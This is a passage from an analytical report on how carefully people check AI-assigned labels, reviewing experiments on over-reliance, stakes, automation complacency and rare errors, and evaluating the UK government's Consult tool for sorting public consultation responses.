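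If most of the saving comes from less searching, machine classification should save more time on long documents than on short ones. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) tested this in clinical coding, where staff label patients' notes with standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. There are thousands of possible codes. Their randomised trial had 15 coders from Norway and Sweden and used a tool that suggests five to seven codes per note. On notes averaging 307 words, the tool saved 123 seconds at the median, or 46%. On notes averaging 166 words, it saved no measurable time. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on the long notes and from 60% to 70% on the short ones, but both gains could be due to chance.

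Length may not be the full explanation, because different people coded the notes of each length with and without the tool. One group of nine coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with the tool, and a second group of six did the reverse. The notes were in Swedish, and six people in the first group were Norwegian, compared with one in the second. If the first group read Swedish more slowly, the trial would overstate the saving on long notes and hide any saving on short ones. If the tool saves the same proportion of time on both, the median times fit a saving of about 27%, close to the result for the court files.

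Other trials of clinical coding had different results for speed. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders in Taiwan improved their median accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.92 with suggested codes. Their median time was 5 minutes 39 seconds without the suggestions and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. Five got faster and three got slower.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM...* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which followed ten certified coders through 10,688 records during 13 weeks of ordinary work at a Taiwanese hospital. Each week, a rotating schedule assigned each coder to manual coding or to one of three AI models. Coders were faster with any of the three than without AI. They saved the most time with one model, PubMedGPT-2, even though another, BioMistral, predicted the codes in the trial's records much more accurately.

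It is hard to say how much of the saving came from the AI. Coders used the AI on 37% of records in October and 91% in December, so manual records came disproportionately from the early weeks. Practice, staffing or a lighter workload could account for part of the difference, and the main analysis didn't adjust for the week. The trial also ended early, when Taiwan moved to a new version of the codes. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI and dropped out.

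### Agreeing is faster than disagreeing

Accepting a label and rejecting one take very different amounts of time, which an average time per check doesn't show. McDonald and colleagues compared reading speeds, in words per minute, by the participant's decision and whether it matched the classifier's prediction.

| Participant's judgement | No prediction | Agreed with prediction | Disagreed with prediction |
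|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 120 | 165 | 116 |
| Not sensitive | 224 | 288 | 188 |

Participants read faster than they did unaided when they agreed with the classifier, and more slowly when they disagreed. They slowed down most when the classifier had flagged a document and they could find nothing sensitive in it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that participants took extra time to make sure they didn't release anything sensitive. A classifier that flags too many documents could therefore make the work slower than having no classifier.

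These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result. Compared with unaided reading, only the gain from agreeing with the machine that a document was sensitive was clearly distinguishable from chance. Participants also chose when to disagree, and they probably did so more often on difficult documents, which take longer anyway.

Each prediction came with a confidence score, which participants could have used to decide where to spend their time, but they made little use of it. They tended to agree with predictions more often when the score was higher, but the differences between low, medium and high confidence were not statistically significant, and reading speed hardly varied with the score. With only eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. McDonald and colleagues also assigned the scores largely at random, so participants lost nothing by ignoring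 them.

When every prediction was correct, participants still overruled the classifier and marked more than a fifth of the harmless documents as sensitive. Nobody had told them how accurate the predictions were, so they had no reason to accept every one.

The law students also rejected some correct recommendations. The assistant alone was right on 92.7% of the requirements, and the students who used it were right on 93.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they would have been more accurate if they had also accepted all its correct recommendations. The figures imply that at least about four in ten of the errors left in their work came from overruling a correct recommendation. Students spent four minutes on each file, and their accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with no checking.

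Worledge and colleagues also measured over-reliance, using a measure close to the strict definition. They counted the cases that the assistant and the students using it got wrong but the students without it got right. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, but found them for most of the requirements. Because the two judgements came from different people, the count can't show what any one student would have decided alone. The gains from accepting correct advice were larger than these losses.

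### Labels that pull judgments towards them

The themes of a public consultation are less clear-cut than court requirements, which have right answers, and a label can change the result without anyone making an obvious mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used excerpts about health and COVID vaccination in New York and 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

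When workers saw no suggestions, their majority vote included only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%. Saying on the screen that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Requiring all five workers to agree doesn't remove the effect, because they have all seen the same suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen.

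GPT-4's suggestions changed the workers' labels enough to alter what an analyst would have reported. Without suggestions, the workers found only four excerpts in which someone based their vaccine decision on data. With suggestions, they found 19, which made one of the rarest motives one of the most common. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when it was scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.47 against the labels of people who hadn't. An office that judges its AI by how often reviewers accept the labels will overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

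The suggestions may have been better than the unaided labels in some cases, since a tired worker can easily forget one of 20 categories. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct labels to compare the two against. Their workers were not experts and had no connection to the communities in the recordings, so they may have been easier to sway than an official who knows the subject.

The suggestions saved no time either, though Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would. Workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Some of the extra time went to rating how helpful the suggestions were.

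A much smaller comparison, in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), had a different result. Two people decided which emotions a text might evoke, first by correcting an AI's labels on 40 texts and then by labelling without them. Correcting the AI's labels took about a third less time. The two people agreed with the AI only slightly less when they couldn't see its labels, which suggests that the labels influenced them only weakly. With two people and so few texts, this only hints that the size of the effect depends on the task.

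People also accept wrong suggestions when the right answer is in front of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The AI's task was extraction rather than sorting, but the checkers still had to compare a suggestion with a document and accept or reject it. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they found accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them.

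This fits the theory of private costs, because finding an error created extra work for the participant, while a wrong figure would have harmed someone else. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to let checkers flag errors with one click and have someone else correct them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

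### The speed of compulsory checking

All of these experiments fixed the share of items checked at 100%. The law students had to mark each requirement as satisfied or not, the coders had to assign codes to each note, and McDonald's participants had to judge each record. An official with 10,000 labelled letters, by contrast, can leave most of them unopened. The results therefore show how fast people check, but not how much they would choose to check.

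The participants also had less reason to skimp on checking than office workers do. McDonald and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, advised them to read every document in full and reviewed their judgements during the sessions to make sure they were paying attention. None of the participants had a backlog. Even so, a student in the court experiment could have accepted a recommendation after reading only the quote.

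Reviewers' habits may also change after the first few hours. They might stop opening the links after seeing the assistant get hundreds of files right, or start reading everything again after being misled by a bad recommendation. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that could show which happens.

In the earlier example, the official's budget was based on checking a label in 20 seconds, a third of the 60 seconds needed to label by hand. Checking was slower in the experiments: McDonald's participants needed about 60% of their unaided time and the law students 74%. At those rates, a letter that takes 60 seconds to label by hand takes between 35 and 44 seconds to check. Checking all 10,000 would take roughly 97 to 123 hours instead of 56, and the saving would fall from 67% to between 26% and 42%, not counting time to set up the system. To save 90%,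 the official could check at most about one letter in six.

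## Experiments on importance, expected accuracy and rare errors

People tend to put in more effort when more is at stake, but they don't reliably catch more of the AI's mistakes. At least four research teams have raised the stakes for people working with an AI. Two found that people relied less on its wrong answers. A third, the only one to use documents, found no clear change, and the fourth found that people took longer and accepted more wrong answers.

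### Paying people to be right

In theory, someone who loses more from a missed error should check more carefully. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the right exit, and a simulated AI suggested one, sometimes wrongly. Participants could trace the path themselves or take the AI's answer.

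In the experiment on pay, 114 people each solved two sets of hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one set and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Seeing both rates may have strengthened the effect, since one cent probably feels smaller to someone who has just earned 50.

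Making the check easier had a larger effect. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, so they could spot where it went through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance more than twice as much as the fifty-fold rise in pay, measured on the scale of the statistical model. In another version, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Highlighting made no difference on easy mazes, presumably because tracing the path by eye already took little effort.

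### Longer decisions and more wrong answers

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) used a task closer to medical diagnosis. Online participants looked at computer-generated "X-rays" of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each creature had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with an AI's diagnoses, 12 of which were wrong.

Of the 52 people in the analysis, 28 were in the raised-stakes group. They read that the disease was life-threatening, and they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other 24 read that the disease was mild, and had a £1.50 bonus that was safe down to 75%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

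When the raised-stakes group had the AI's diagnosis, they took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each decision. They also accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, a small to medium effect (r = 0.27), and were no more accurate overall. They had good reason not to copy the AI, because following it every time would have made them right on 70% of the images and lost them the whole £4.50 bonus. The same score would have lost only part of the £1.50 bonus.

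Because participants had already judged each image alone, Johnson could also measure over-reliance by the strict definition. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, the median share of right answers they gave up was 58% in the low-stakes group and 67% in the raised-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). People in the low-stakes group who took longer over an image were more likely to stick with a correct first answer, but the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the raised-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who are under pressure and unsure of their own judgement may defer to the AI.

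The sample was small, and none of this involved documents or experts. It is also unclear what the experiment changed in people's minds. Both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of five out of five, so the story about the deadly disease had no measurable effect on perceived importance, although the scale couldn't show much difference when most people chose the top rating. The tougher accuracy target may have mattered more than the story.

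### Stakes and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A checker who is unsure can also decline to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. The AI in the study nearly always got these questions wrong.

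Three of the experiments varied the stakes. Some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while answering "I don't know" cost nothing. The arrows in the table point from the results without stakes to the results with stakes.

| Outcome | Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (0 to 100) | Study 2 | 29.6 → 37.7 | 75.9 → 73.5 |
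| Correct answers | Study 2 | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| | Study 3 | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| | Study 4 | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |
| "I don't know" | Study 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% |
| | Study 3 | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% |
| | Study 4 | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% |

When people worked without the AI, the risk of losing money raised their confidence by about eight points, and they also got more answers right. With the AI, people were far more confident to begin with, and the small drop in confidence under that risk could be due to chance. The risk therefore did little to make them doubt answers that were mostly wrong.

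In Studies 3 and 4, however, stakes improved accuracy only for people who had the AI, because they had bad advice to ignore. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its tables show this result.) In Studies 2 and 3, the two where people had to ask for the advice, those with money at stake asked less often. They asked on 4.9 of six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4, and on 4.5 in Study 3, compared with 5.3.

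Even so, they relied on the AI far too much. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures imply that people playing for money with the AI lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions. Those without it lost about four cents, and someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere, so the fact that participants asked the AI less often is evidence that they relied on it less, but not that they checked more. The AI in the study was also almost always wrong, while an AI that sorts documents is usually right, so people may have better reasons to follow it. If labels have a similar effect, though, reviewers who see them will pass fewer doubtful letters to a colleague for a second opinion.

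### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Material | Higher stakes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes | 50 cents per maze instead of one | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Johnson | Invented X-rays | Larger bonus, deadlier disease | People took longer and accepted more wrong answers |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film questions | Ten cents won or lost per answer | People with AI asked it less and were right more often |
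| Beck and colleagues | Tables in company reports | £0.75 for the most accurate tenth | No clear change |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. People can take longer to decide and still make more mistakes, because they may spend the time looking at an image without checking whether the AI is right. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower people were more accurate once the analysis adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

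Vasconcelos and Johnson, however, both counted how many wrong answers people accepted, and found opposite effects. The task probably explains part of the difference. Anyone who traces a maze can tell for certain whether the AI is right, while a longer look at one of Johnson's X-rays may leave a person just as unsure. The experiment with company reports found a similar contrast between two kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the errors where the AI had garbled a number, but 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules, which a bonus can't teach even if it makes people look harder.

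For the official with 10,000 letters, higher stakes should therefore help most with labels that a careful reading can settle, such as whether a letter mentions rents. They may help much less with a label such as "supports the law with reservations", on which two careful readers could disagree.

The bonus in the document experiment may also have been too weak. Only the top tenth of participants could win it, and Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have thought they had no chance, or may already have been trying their best. So the result doesn't show that clerks would ignore a serious consequence such as a lawsuit.

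There is little evidence about actual checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond when a company's or hospital's AI gives them false information, but reports no new experiment or measurements of checking. It separates being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and distinguishes trying to check from finding the error. Of the 18 studies in its table, only six examined checking, while nearly all measured reliance.

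None of the 18 studies varied the subject of the information to test whether people check important subjects more. Some, for instance, used only medical questions and had no less serious subject for comparison. Blanchard and colleagues therefore leave open whether people check an answer more closely because its subject is risky.

In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers, but the responses as a whole suggested that people didn't check consistently. The survey was about general information, not document sorting.

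*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) comes closer to measuring checking. Participants saw an AI's uncertainty displayed at different levels of detail, and the researchers logged the AI-provided links they opened and the web searches they ran. The display that made people agree with the AI more was different from the one that made them check less, so how often people accept the AI's answers is a poor guide to how much they check.

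None of the four experiments on importance let participants choose how many sorted documents to open, and neither did the experiments in the previous section. The share of documents people check could therefore depend on importance much more or much less than these results suggest.

### When people expect the AI to be right

People also tend to check less when they expect a machine to be right, which researchers call automation complacency. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured it in a simulated control room by recording how much of the relevant information people looked at before following an automated diagnosis. People who had seen occasional failures in training checked more. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency as a matter of attention. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises their view, people pay less attention to whatever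 the machine is handling.

Based on studies of aviation and similar work, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of mistake people make with automated systems. They overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In document sorting, the first would leave relevant documents in the discarded pile, and the second would leave wrong labels on documents that someone had opened.

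The experiment closest to sorting documents used job applications. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to go through 44 applications each and choose whom to interview purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters either worked alone or received advice from an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or always right. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, learning after each decision whether they had been right.

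Recruiters had to click buttons to see an application's details, so the number of clicks showed how much they had looked at. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each application, put in less effort and followed the AI's advice more readily than those with the 75%-accurate AI. They also made less accurate decisions. The difference came from more experienced recruiters, because they were better at improving on the weaker AI's advice.

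In Lijo's basic model, a checker who knows the error rate lets no more errors through when the AI improves, but these recruiters did worse with the better AI even though they knew its accuracy. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people either do the full work or follow the AI. Suppose careful reading always gives the right answer, but a recruiter thinks it is worth doing only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter reads everything and makes no mistakes, but if it is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter reads nothing and gets 15% wrong.

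Real readers aren't perfect, so the actual effect should be smaller. The applications were also unusual, since recruiters rarely judge people on numeracy alone. Still, the participants were professionals reading documents, and they earned up to $20 extra for accuracy.

A few early successes or failures may not be enough to change how people check. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how well people judged the next seven. But the safety report cites research in which early experience strongly shaped later behaviour. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told the AI's accuracy and got feedback, while people checking the company reports had to notice the early mistakes themselves, and many may have missed them.

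People sped up whatever the early suggestions were like, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 on each of the rest. This could be due to practice or flagging attention, and it's impossible to tell which from the times alone. People also spent almost as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so most of them don't seem to have paused when a suggestion was wrong.

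Over weeks of use, people have many more successes to learn from. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, and one described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. These people were mostly supervising software agents rather than sorting documents. Some accounts also suggested that people could reduce their checking without noticing. If so, an office can't rely on its staff to report whether they still check.

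### When errors are rare

A good AI leaves few errors, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 study, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects radiologists and airport security staff, and describes it as stubborn. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the target appears in well under 1% of cases in both jobs.

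If people looked for the same length of time in both of Wolfe's conditions, the rise in missed targets from 7% to 30% would imply that finding a target took about 2.2 times as long. The official in the earlier example checks each letter for 20 seconds, and the AI mislabels 0.2% of them. If finding errors took that much longer, the official would miss about eight wrong labels per 10,000 letters instead of three. But people may have given up sooner when targets were rare, in which case looking for longer would reduce the misses.

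Adding more checkers doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled sets of items in which between 10% and 90% were positive. Individuals missed a larger share of the positives when positives were rare, and so did groups when their answers were pooled. In one experiment where 10% of items were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positives, and pooling more judgements raised the miss rate further. This is because a majority vote misses a positive whenever most of the voters miss it. If five people each independently miss 60% of the positives, their majority vote misses 68%, but if they each miss 40%, it misses only 32%.

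### Documents may work differently from images

With documents, rarity may have the opposite effect. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same documents in different sets. People who saw the documents in a set chosen as likely to be relevant judged them relevant 42% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw them in a set chosen at random or because a classifier was unsure about it.

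A random set usually holds fewer relevant documents, so the image studies would predict that people say "relevant" less often there, not more. A likely explanation is that relevance is a matter of degree, so people's judgments depend on the surrounding documents. A borderline letter about rents looks weak among 20 letters about evictions but stands out among letters about parking. In the image studies, whether a suitcase contains a weapon doesn't depend on the suitcases before it. However, the sets in this experiment also contained different kinds of documents, so rarity wasn't the only difference between them.

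When readers check a sample of the discarded documents, it matters a great deal whether they miss relevant documents or wrongly mark irrelevant ones as relevant. In the ACEDS example described earlier, lawyers had found 4,000 relevant documents. Readers then checked a sample of 383 from the 100,000 unread documents and marked five as relevant. If they made no errors, recall was about 75%. If they missed 30% of the relevant documents in the sample, as people did with Wolfe's rare targets, recall was about 68%. But if they caught every relevant document and also wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, nearly four of the five were false alarms, and recall was about 93%.

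Researchers have tested several ways to reduce misses, nearly all with images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* found a smaller effect in more motivated participants, which is some evidence that caring about the task helps when targets are rare. *The message matters* studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and found that changing its yes-or-no recommendations affected how many cancers people detected. An office might therefore get different results from the same AI depending on whether the screen shows "not relevant" or "probably not relevant", but none of these studies tested this with documents.

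Confidence scores could help by letting people check the doubtful documents as a separate batch, where errors are more common. In the earlier example, 15% of labels were wrong among the 1,000 letters the AI flagged as doubtful, and only about 0.6% among the other 9,000. Someone checking the doubtful batch would come across an error about every seven letters, which is often enough to stay alert. Errors among the other 9,000 would still be very rare, so a reader could easily miss the few that turn up in a sample.

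Another remedy is to plant known targets so that people come across targets more often. The official could add 100 deliberately mislabelled letters to the pile. Checking them would take 58 to 73 minutes, at the 35 to 44 seconds per letter worked out earlier for this official. The share left uncorrected would give an estimate of the share of the AI's own errors that the checkers were missing.

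## Public consultations sorted by AI in the UK government

Unlike the participants in the experiments, public bodies that use Consult decide for themselves how much to check, and the amount has varied widely. The Scottish Government had people check every answer, while the Independent Water Commission had them check a sample. The Department for Work and Pensions had people check tens of thousands of answers before deciding whether to use the tool on the full set.

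### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to sort the free-text answers people give in public consultations. Without it, officials read some of the answers, draw up a list of themes, and then read every answer and label it by hand.

*Consult*, DSIT's official record of the tool, describes a chain of instructions to a language model, which was GPT-4o when DSIT published the record in May 2025. For each question, the model goes through the answers in batches and lists the topics it finds. It then merges duplicate topics and rewords them neutrally. Officials can add, merge, split or remove themes at the next step, theme sign-off. Finally, in theme mapping, the model goes through every answer again and assigns it themes from the approved list.

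Reviewers check the mapping on a screen that shows one answer next to a list of themes, with Consult's selections already ticked. They change any ticks that seem wrong, save the result and move on to the next answer. Accepting Consult's selections therefore takes less work than correcting them.

Reviewers check answers, not whole responses. One person's response can contain answers to many questions, so the two counts can be very different.

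### Scotland: checking every answer

The first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 responses. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that four policy officials signed off the themes and six reviewers then checked the labels on every answer. The median check took 23 seconds, and 77% took less than a minute. Makinson and colleagues don't give the total number of answers, but reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, on about 14% of answers, so there were probably around 5,500. At 23 seconds each, checking them would take about 35 hours.

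Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 60% of answers. To give credit for labels that were partly right, Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer adds C, precision is 100% because both assigned themes were right, and recall is 67% because Consult found two of the three themes. The F1 score is then 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The average in Scotland was 0.76, excluding answers with no themes. F1 is calculated as if the reviewer's labels were correct, although Makinson and colleagues point out that themes are often a matter of opinion.

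Signing off the themes was harder than checking the labels. The officials went through several rounds of changes, each with new versions of the documents, and found every round as difficult as the last. They couldn't edit the themes after sign-off, so they felt the list had to be perfect. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations, though they noted that drawing up themes by hand is also slow and tiring. They don't say how many hours the sign-off took, so the 23 seconds per answer covers only part of the human work.

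Some of that effort may have been unnecessary. Reviewers often chose "Other" because no theme on the approved list fitted, but when they looked again, they found that Consult's original long list had usually covered the point. They said they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less.

The reviewers also wanted to stop checking everything. One said "it would be great not to have to do 100% checking". But they wanted people to keep doing some checking, and they needed more confidence in the labels before they would check less.

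### The Water Commission: checking a sample

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

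The experts can't have checked every answer in 22 hours. Even if each response contained only one answer, they would have had 1.6 seconds for each. At about 20 seconds per check, the rate in the other two evaluations, they had time for roughly 4,000 checks. Two groups of experts reviewed the labels, so if the 22 hours covers both, they may have checked only about 2,000 different answers. These figures are inferences, because the Independent Water Commission (2025) mentions only "a sample of responses" without giving its size. But it is safe to conclude that most of the labels went unchecked.

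The Commission treated responses differently depending on how they arrived.

| Type of response | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two campaign surveys based on the official questions | 44,199 | Matching questions joined the main analysis, others considered separately |
| Official online questionnaire | 1,605 | Consult helped identify themes in free-text answers |
| Another campaign survey and a template letter | 4,146 | Considered separately |
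| Email and post | 164 | Policy experts read long submissions individually |

The long submissions came from water companies, regulators, environmental groups and other organisations. They all arrived by email or post, so they made up at most 0.3% of the responses. Experts reviewed each one by hand, which the UK government said was to make sure the team considered stakeholders' views thoroughly.

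This is the clearest sign in the three evaluations that people give more attention to documents they think are important. Importance may not be the only reason, though, because the long submissions also ignored the questionnaire's format, which would have made them hard to sort by question. The Commission's experts also read the important submissions themselves instead of checking labels on them, so this doesn't show that people check the AI's work more carefully when more is at stake.

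### Work and pensions: 105,000 checks

The largest evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered a consultation on reforming disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two people checked each of the first 17,000 answers, and in a second phase one person checked each of the other 70,738. For 15 of the questions, the second phase covered all the answers available at that point. The median check took 19 seconds. In the second phase, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of answers.

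Reviewers made 104,738 checks, counting the first 17,000 answers twice. At 19 seconds each, this comes to 553 hours, or more than four hours per reviewer. The true total is probably higher, because 22% of checks took at least a minute. If the fastest half averaged 10 seconds, the next 28% averaged 35 seconds and the slowest 22% took exactly a minute, the mean would be 28 seconds and the total about 815 hours. However, some of the longest recorded times may include breaks, because the software recorded only when each answer first appeared on the screen.

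The department did this work to decide whether to use Consult on the full set of answers after the consultation closed. Once it closed, a single reviewer checked 200 more answers per question, or 3,400 in total, in case the later answers were different. Reviewers again left 73% unchanged. The evaluation therefore shows how much checking the department wanted before trusting the tool, not how much it would do every time.

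The timings suggest that most reviewers did read the answers. The table shows the average length of the answers they checked at each speed.

| Time spent | Scotland | Work and pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 12 words | 14 words |
| 5–10 seconds | 20 words | 21 words |
| 10–20 seconds | 35 words | 33 words |
| 20–30 seconds | 48 words | 44 words |
| 30–40 seconds | 68 words | 52 words |
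| 40–60 seconds | 90 words | 60 words |
| Over 60 seconds | 138 words | 70 words |

At 250 words a minute, a person can read 14 words in about three seconds and 33 words in about eight. That leaves a little time to look at the themes, although some Scottish questions had as many as 18. These are averages, so some reviewers could have clicked through long answers without reading them.

The benefits consultation arguably had higher stakes than the Scottish one on cosmetic procedures, but its median check was four seconds shorter. Its reviewers weren't necessarily less careful, because in the slower half of the table they spent as long on an answer of 60 or 70 words as the Scottish reviewers spent on a much longer one.

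### Why the agreement figures flatter Consult

The Incubator for AI reported that Consult's labels were closer to a reviewer's (a score of 0.816) than two reviewers' labels were to each other (0.710). The design of the test makes this result likely even if Consult is worse than a person.

All the reviewers started from Consult's labels. If two of them each changed a random 20% of the labels, each would agree with Consult on 80% of answers, but both would keep Consult's label on only 64%. Unless they often made identical changes, they would agree with each other less than with Consult.

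People who accept Consult's labels without reading the answers also count as agreeing with it. Experiments have shown that labels influence even people who do read the answers, and the Department for Transport's tests of a similar tool suggest the same. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool scored 0.75 when people labelled answers without seeing the AI's choices, and 0.93 when people started from the AI's labels and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so the influence of the labels may explain only part of the gap.

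Another weakness of the work and pensions comparison is that the figure for two reviewers comes from the first phase and the figure for Consult comes from the second. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases. Clearer themes could have helped two reviewers agree more too, but nobody measured that.

The evaluation's annex covers a separate set of answers, from a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult's agreement scores with the two reviewers were 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. Better themes could explain the increase, but so could reviewers becoming more willing to accept what they saw. The Incubator for AI called the results encouraging.

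In its publicity for the water review, the government used an even easier test. It said that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favoured Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. According to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on between 64% and 69% of answers. If those are the rates for the two groups, Consult's lead over the 55% is between 9 and 14 percentage points, not 28.

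The same figures imply that both groups kept Consult's labels on about 50% of answers (64 + 69 − 83). The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so they made the same correction on only about 5%, and nearly all their agreement came from both accepting Consult's labels.

### The case for trusting the labels anyway

Both groups changed Consult's labels on about 17% of the water answers, and they chose the same replacement less than a third of the time. Many of these answers probably have no single correct set of themes. If so, two people would also disagree about them, and counting every change as an AI error would be unfair.

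The government also tested the AI against a separate standard. In November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct labels. DSIT reports that the AI matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers, who agreed with each other 62% of the time. The two advisers also made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place, on almost 2.5% of answers, while the AI made none.

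Officials also care more about which themes are most common than about the label on any single answer. In the work and pensions evaluation, reviewers' corrections moved themes that appeared in at least 5% of answers by an average of only half a place in the ranking, and none by more than three places. Reviewers changed labels about equally often for people with and without disabilities (27.0% and 27.6%).

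Many labels can be wrong without changing the rankings, if the mistakes affect all themes in the same way. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their standards Consult tends to miss themes more often than it adds wrong ones. If it misses the same share of each theme, every count is too low but the ranking stays the same.

In Scotland the mistakes were less evenly spread. On one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A had fallen to 250. Makinson and colleagues chose this question to show how little the ranking changed, and no theme moved more than one place. But a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer after the corrections. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

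This argument also means that what a sample check can justify depends on how the labels will be used. The water sample fails the clean-audit rule, which requires a long run of correct labels, because reviewers changed about a third of its labels. The Commission could still justify leaving the rest unchecked if it only needed a rough ranking. But the sample wouldn't justify relying on the label of any particular answer, or assuming that a rare but important point would reach the people writing the report.

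### How much time Consult saves

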